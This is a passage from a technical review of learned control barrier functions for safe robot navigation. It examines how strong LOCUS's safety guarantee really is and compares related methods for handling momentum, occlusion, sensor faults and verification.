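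In new layouts of the same size and density, the car avoided collisions in 97.9% of 96 runs and reached the goal safely in 93.8%. The MPC baseline scored 97.9% and 94.8%. As with LOCUS, the learned controller roughly matched MPC with far less computation at run time.

They tested the trained controller, without retraining, at up to twice the density and in a square with sides of 6 units. The hardest combination had 36 obstacles. To make the comparison fair, they generated each layout at the highest density and removed obstacles at random to get the sparser versions. Safety generally fell as density rose. At a fixed density, performance generally fell as the square grew. Chauhan and Garg suggest this may be due to longer routes and more encounters with obstacles.

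A controller whose risk per metre stays the same will crash in a larger share of runs if the runs are longer. A lower score in a larger scene therefore does not prove that the barrier function generalises badly. Similarly, a perfect score over 10-second runs, such as that of LOCUS, does not show that a controller would be safe for an hour of driving.

Two other experiments used a simpler robot that can accelerate in any direction. When training checked the barrier condition only one step ahead, the robot avoided collisions in 84% of runs, compared with 100% when training checked six steps ahead. This supports their criticism of one-step checks for robots with momentum, although LOCUS makes its check while driving as well as in training. In the other experiment, they disturbed the robot's motion at random. The safety rate stayed near 98% under mild disturbances and fell to 54% under the strongest,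 which typically shifted the robot by almost its own radius at every step. All of this was in simulation, and LOCUS was not among the baselines.

### When a barrier function provably carries over

Every result so far is a success rate measured in a sample of places. A proof would have to cover maps that nobody has tested. One way to attempt such a proof is to learn a barrier function for a single obstacle and reuse it for each obstacle on the map.

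Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026), in *CN-CBF*, do this for robots moving among pedestrians. Their network takes as input the position and motion of one obstacle relative to the robot. The controller evaluates the network for every obstacle and combines the values with a smooth approximation of the maximum (in the sign convention used here), so that the most dangerous obstacle has the most influence. In simulation, the method raised success rates by up to 18% over the strongest baseline. But they did not formally verify the learned function, so the evidence that it transfers is again experimental.

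*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) works out when such reuse is justified. The difficulty is that relative coordinates may leave out something that affects how they change. Consider an aircraft that can push only along its own upward axis. If it approaches an obstacle from above, it can brake with its engine, but if it approaches from below, it can only cut the thrust and let gravity slow it down. Distance and closing speed can be identical in both cases, so a barrier function that takes only those as inputs cannot account for the difference in braking power.

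Their condition, called closure, is that the relative coordinates and the chosen action together determine how the coordinates change. If something is missing, the generalised version requires the coordinates at least to determine the range of values it could take. The single-obstacle barrier function must then meet two requirements throughout a bounded range of relative coordinates:

- It is positive wherever the robot is inside the obstacle or its safety margin.
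- Near the boundary between safe and unsafe, some action satisfies the barrier condition, even for the least favourable value of the missing information.

If it does, then by the theorem the function satisfies the same requirements for every obstacle of the same family on every map, as long as the relative coordinates stay in that range. This is because the rate at which the barrier value changes depends only on the relative coordinates, the action and the missing information. With several obstacles, the robot stays safe if at every moment some action satisfies the conditions for all of them. Bhave and Khound assume that such an action always exists.

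They also give a quick test to apply before training. The threshold is the number of variables that describe the robot plus the number that describe the obstacle, minus the number of independent ways to shift or rotate the whole scene without changing the physics. If there are fewer independent relative coordinates than this threshold, symmetry alone cannot guarantee closure.

Bhave and Khound do not examine a Dubins car, but the count is simple. The car has three variables (two for position and one for heading), and a circular obstacle has three (its centre and radius). The scene can shift in two directions and rotate, which removes three variables and leaves 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. The obstacle's position in the car's frame and its radius provide these three coordinates. Their rates of change depend only on the coordinates themselves and the car's forward speed and turning rate. The same fact lets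 LOCUS predict a scan by shifting and rotating points. Distance and radius alone are not enough to predict how the distance changes, because that also depends on where the car is heading.

The theorem still does not cover LOCUS. Its learned term takes the whole scan as input, so a check with one obstacle would give no information about its value when several are in view.

Experiments support the aircraft example. Bhave and Khound trained one barrier function with the direction to the obstacle and one without it, then started the aircraft at speed from below an obstacle. In the 65 starts where braking alone could have prevented a crash, the aircraft crashed 16 times using the function without the direction and 5 times using the function with it. The two functions did equally well in starts from above, where braking is stronger.

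They also trained a barrier function for a simulated quadrotor and tested it on 24 maps that they had not used during development. In two sets of 288 runs from rest, the quadrotor never collided, and it reached the goal in 99.0% of one set and 97.2% of the other. Safeguards outside the theory contributed to these results. Before each action, the controller simulates what will follow and brakes if the result looks unsafe. Without this check, 5 of 576 runs ended in a collision. With the check but no barrier function, 10 or 23 of 288 runs did, depending on how far ahead the controller simulated.

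The theorem holds only if its two requirements are met throughout the chosen range, but Bhave and Khound checked them only on samples. For the aircraft, they drew small regions of the range at random, and their software proved the second requirement on 97.2% of those it tested. For the quadrotor, they checked only individual points. They describe the outcome as a statistical estimate of where the requirements hold, not a proof over the whole range. The outcome applies only to stationary spheres.

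## Judging the safety guarantee

The case for LOCUS's safety consists of a proof, a sampled check and a set of test runs. The proof shows by induction that a robot stays safe for all time if it has a valid barrier function and predicts its next scan accurately. It does not show that the trained networks meet those conditions. Dawson and colleagues partly checked this after training by drawing 100,000 random states, and found that in every one at least one action satisfied the barrier condition. The 500 collision-free simulated runs show how the controller behaves, and would be evidence of safety even if the certificates were invalid.

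Dawson and his co-authors describe the strength of their result differently in different places. In the paper's introduction, they write of certificates that are "valid with high probability". In the part on verification, they acknowledge that the sampling analysis "falls short of a formal proof", and that sensor noise and errors in the predicted scans may prevent the guarantees from holding in practice. Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues leave out these caveats on the project's web page, *LOCUS*, where they write that the approach "lets us guarantee safety for robots". In its code release, however, REALM warns that it cannot guarantee the controllers' safety on a user's own system.

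The admission in the paper's verification section is the accurate description of the guarantee. A trained function is either valid or not, and a random sample can only show, with some confidence, that the conditions fail in a small share of states. If the robot reaches one of those states, the induction no longer holds. The paper cites statistical methods that turn a sample into a probabilistic guarantee, but these require the conditions to hold with some margin at every sampled point, and the paper reports no margin for its own check.

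### What the 100,000 states show

Dawson and colleagues do not calculate an error bound from their check, but the calculation used earlier for the 500 runs gives one. If a share p of all states failed, the chance of finding no failure in 100,000 independent states would be (1 − p)^100,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.00003. So with 95% confidence, at most about 3 in 100,000 states fail.

The bound applies only to states drawn in the same way as the sample. The paper does not specify the obstacle layouts used for the sample, and a bound for one set of layouts does not carry over to new ones. The robot also does not visit states at random. Suppose that 0.003% of states fail and that they all lie in a band around the obstacles that contains 1% of all states. Then 0.3% of the states in the band would fail. In exploratory mode the robot stays in such a band. If it covered the band evenly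 and made ten decisions per second, it would meet a failing state about every 33 seconds.

### Why standing still passes the check

The check is also easier to pass than it looks. In a static scene, standing still satisfies the barrier condition not only for the distance formula, as noted earlier, but for any h, an argument that the paper does not make. A stationary robot's next scan equals the present one, so h(next) = h(now), and the condition becomes

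h(now) ≤ α · h(now), or (1 − α) · h(now) ≤ 0, which holds whenever h(now) ≤ 0.

A robot that can stop at once therefore passes the check in every state where h ≤ 0, even if the network has learned nothing useful.

The argument assumes that zero speed is an allowed action. The paper gives no input limits, so readers cannot confirm this, but a very low speed would work almost as well. With the plain distance formula and α = 0.5, an action that moves the robot 5 mm satisfies the condition wherever the clearance beyond the safety margin is at least 1 cm.

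Where h is positive, the check requires the robot to bring h down to α·h or less in a single step, so passing there shows that the robot can start to recover from an unsafe reading. The paper does not report how many of the 100,000 states had a positive h. If a tenth of them did, the 95% bound for that region would be 0.03%, ten times the overall figure.

The reported check does not test whether h is positive at every dangerous reading, which is what matters most for a robot that can stop at once. A function equal to −1 everywhere would pass the check at all 100,000 states, although the unsafe term in the training loss guards against this case. The paper reports only the total loss, not how often h had the wrong sign. A direct test would draw many states with a return inside the margin d_c and count those where h is negative.

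### Robots with momentum

Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism in *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*. They say the hard part of learning a barrier function is ensuring that the robot can stay in the safe region forever. They write that some earlier work avoided this "by considering oversimplistic first-order systems", citing the LOCUS paper. A first-order robot can stop at once, but in a second-order system the command sets the acceleration, so a moving robot takes time to stop.

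Derajić illustrates the difference with a robot heading straight for a wall. At speed v and with maximum braking a, the robot needs v²/(2a) to stop. With a = 2 m/s², the limit that Harms and colleagues use for their drone, this distance is 0.25 m at 1 m/s and 1 m at 2 m/s. A robot moving at 2 m/s that is 0.8 m from the wall has not hit it yet but can no longer avoid a collision.

A one-step check of the distance formula would miss this. In 0.1 s at 2 m/s the robot travels 20 cm, and full braking shortens that by only 1 cm. With d_c = 0.2 m and α = 0.5, the braking robot passes the check if it is at least 0.58 m from the wall, although a crash is unavoidable at any distance below 1 m. Training could not correct this in LOCUS's barrier function, because its only input is the lidar scan, so the same scan gives the same h whether the robot is at rest or moving at 2 m/s.

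Harms and colleagues therefore give their network the velocity as well as the scan. In the sign convention used here, their barrier function is

h = xᵀPx − 1,

where x holds the robot's velocity and its position relative to the place where it took the scan, and P is a matrix that the network computes from the scan and x. At rest in that place, x is zero and h is −1, so the formula always classifies stopping there as safe. They found that the ordinary barrier condition gave too little information to train such a function from random samples, and they trained on a stricter matrix version of it.

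They then tested the result on 1,000 scans held out of training, with 256 random states for each. The decay condition failed in 1.133% of cases, and the barrier function had the wrong sign at 0.084% of the obstacle states. This test was harder than the one on which LOCUS got a perfect score. The robot could not pass by standing still, and the decay condition had to hold for the action that a learned controller chose, whereas the LOCUS check only required that some action satisfy it. Reporting the sign errors separately also makes the result more informative.

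In simulation, Harms and colleagues gave the drone a constant command that would have caused a crash in every run. When the barrier function corrected the command, the drone avoided collisions in 97.0% to 99.7% of runs, depending on the number of pillars in its way.

### Surfaces the scan does not show

LOCUS's predicted scan leaves out surfaces not yet seen. With the margin γ that Dawson and colleagues suggest for such errors, the barrier condition becomes

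h(next) ≤ α · h(now) − γ.

They do not give a value for γ, but one can be derived from geometry for the plain distance formula in a static scene. A step of length s cannot bring any surface nearer by more than s, whether or not the robot has seen it. The nearest point in the shifted scan cannot be more than s farther away than before. The prediction can therefore overestimate the next clearance by at most 2s. At half a metre per second and ten steps per second, γ = 10 cm is enough, and an action that does not move the robot needs no margin. The bound assumes that the beams are dense enough to detect the nearest surface, and it does not cover the learned term, which could change abruptly when a new surface comes into view.

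Hidden static surfaces are more dangerous to a robot that needs room to brake. In *SEAMLiS*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study robots that explore using sensors with a limited field of view. Such a robot may point its sensor towards areas it needs to map while it moves sideways, and then detect an obstacle in its path too late to stop. By then a barrier function may have no allowed action left. Their controller lets the sensor point elsewhere only while the robot can still observe the edge of the known free space in time to brake. Otherwise it turns the sensor to face the direction of travel. LOCUS avoids this problem because its lidar covers all directions, but the lidar's range is finite and objects block its view.

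Harms and colleagues avoid predicting the next scan. Each scan defines a safe region around the place where the robot took it. The controller switches to a new scan only if the robot's current state is safe according to that scan. Otherwise, perhaps because a surface has just come into view, the controller keeps the previous scan and tracks the robot's movement since then by adding up its velocity. This works because the robot can stay in the old safe region indefinitely.

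The safety theorem requires the barrier function to be valid for every possible scan, and the failures in the paper's tests show that the trained network does not fully meet this condition. The scene must also be static, because otherwise a region that was free when the robot scanned it may not stay free. Tracking errors build up over time, which limits how long the controller may rely on an old scan.

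Moving obstacles need a different approach, since a person may walk out from behind a wall. In *OcclusionCBF*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) assume a known upper limit on the speed of any hidden obstacle. If that limit is 1 m/s, an obstacle could be up to 2 m outside the hidden region after two seconds. The controller enlarges every hidden region accordingly, adds a safety radius, and simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as moving away from the region. It changes the planned action as little as possible while keeping the backup manoeuvre collision-free.

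Kim and colleagues prove that the robot avoids every hidden obstacle whose motion the prediction covers. The proof requires that the backup manoeuvre end in a state from which the robot can remain safe, and that it still be available after each new observation. The proof also treats time as continuous, while the program checks the manoeuvre only at selected moments. They acknowledge that these checks do not rule out violations in between.

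In a simulated space 30 m square, OcclusionCBF had the highest success rate at every obstacle density among the controllers that did not relax their safety conditions. At the highest densities, it completed the route in 86% of runs with a robot that steers like a Dubins car and in 70% with one that has momentum. In the other runs, the robot collided or the controller could not find an allowed action. The theorem rules out both outcomes when its conditions hold. In a hardware test, a second robot came out from behind a wall. OcclusionCBF steered away before the second robot appeared, while a controller that considered only visible obstacles reacted too late and crashed.

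### Gaps between the beams

One metre away, neighbouring beams are about 20 cm apart, so a chair leg 3 cm wide usually falls between them and no beam hits it. A beam is sure to hit the leg only when it is within about 15 cm, which is already inside a safety margin of 20 cm. LOCUS's theory assumes there are no such thin objects, although real rooms contain them.

On the TurtleBot, much of this problem comes from the processing rather than the sensor, because LOCUS keeps only 32 of the scanner's 360 readings. With all 360, neighbouring readings would be less than 2 cm apart at one metre. Harms and colleagues also reduce their lidar data to 32 numbers, but they divide the scan into sectors and keep the shortest distance in each, so a chair leg that the sensor detects is not lost. LOCUS could likewise keep the nearest point in each sector, and its distance term could use all 360 readings without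 retraining.

### Noise and faulty sensors

Ordinary noise is easy to allow for in the distance term. If no reading is wrong by more than 2 cm, the nearest surface is at most 2 cm closer than the scan shows, so widening the margin by 2 cm is enough. Allowing for noise in the learned term requires a limit on how much its output can change when the readings change slightly, and the paper does not provide one.

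Delay may matter more than small errors in the lidar readings. When Harms and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm to their simulated lidar, the success rate did not fall, and in some settings it rose slightly. They attribute the rise to keeping the shortest distance in each sector. When they also delayed the robot's response by 0.1 s, the success rate fell by between 1.4 and 2.8 percentage points.

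A faulty sensor is a different problem because its errors have no useful limit. A false return close to the robot makes LOCUS stop or turn away unnecessarily, while a missing return can hide a wall. In *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024) assume the designer can list the groups of sensors that might fail together but does not know which group has failed. For each group, the controller estimates the robot's state from the remaining sensors, then searches for a single action that satisfies the barrier condition for all the estimates.

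If there is no such action, the controller compares the estimates in pairs. For each pair, it computes another estimate that leaves out both suspect groups, then discards whichever of the two disagrees with this new estimate. With four possible faults, the controller needs ten estimates, four original ones and six for the pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe with a chosen probability if the estimates are accurate enough and a compatible action exists.

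The method cannot simply be added to LOCUS. It needs enough sensors to estimate the state after removing any two suspect groups, but LOCUS has only one lidar for detecting obstacles. It also defines safety in terms of the robot's state, so the designer has to know the unsafe region in advance. A second, independent distance sensor would be a more direct remedy for LOCUS.

### Verifying the networks or searching for failures

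In their survey, Dawson and colleagues describe three ways to verify a learned certificate. The first is to sample many points and extrapolate, as the LOCUS paper does informally. This method takes the least computation, but its guarantees are probabilistic and the error bounds tend to be loose.

The second method checks the condition on a grid and uses a limit L on how steeply it can change. If neighbouring grid points are 2τ apart and the condition holds with a margin of at least L·τ at each of them, it also holds everywhere in between. This gives a proof, but the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of inputs. For a Dubins car in one known room, 100 values for each of its three state variables make a million points, which is manageable, but the proof would cover only that room. To cover all rooms, the grid would have to run over the lidar readings, and just ten values for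 each of 32 beams make 10³² combinations.

The third method gives the network and the robot's dynamics to a solver, which either proves that the conditions hold everywhere or finds a counterexample. The designer can add the counterexamples to the training data and retrain. According to the survey, as of 2022 researchers had demonstrated such methods on certificate networks of 16 and 30 neurons, and even more advanced tools were limited to fewer than 200. LOCUS's barrier function has 192 hidden neurons, but part of the network runs separately for each of the 32 lidar points, so a solver would have to handle more than 3,000 neurons.

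For certificates that nobody has verified, the survey recommends a monitor that runs alongside the controller. In LOCUS, the monitor would switch to a fail-safe mode if the new value of h exceeded α times the previous one. This takes almost no extra computation, because the controller already computes h. It works well if the robot can stop at once, but the alarm may come too late for a robot with momentum. The monitor also relies on h, so it would miss a dangerous scan with a negative h. Comparing the nearest return directly with d_c would catch that error.

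In his 2024 thesis, Dawson focuses on finding failures before deployment. He argues that designers must be able to verify an autonomous system, ideally without the risk and cost of real-world tests, and that existing methods do little to help designers fix the failures those methods uncover. His tools automatically build a mathematical model of the system from its simulation program and use it to search for conditions that cause failure. One tool predicts a varied set of failures instead of only the worst one, and another infers the likely causes of failures from noisy real-world data. He applied them to systems including camera-guided vehicles, power grids and an air transport network.

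A targeted search can find failures that random sampling would miss. If one state in ten million failed, a random sample of 100,000 would have a 1% chance of including one. For LOCUS, a search could vary the obstacle layout and the robot's position to look for a scan with a return inside the safety margin but a negative h. One such scan would prove the barrier function invalid, although failing to find one would not prove it valid.
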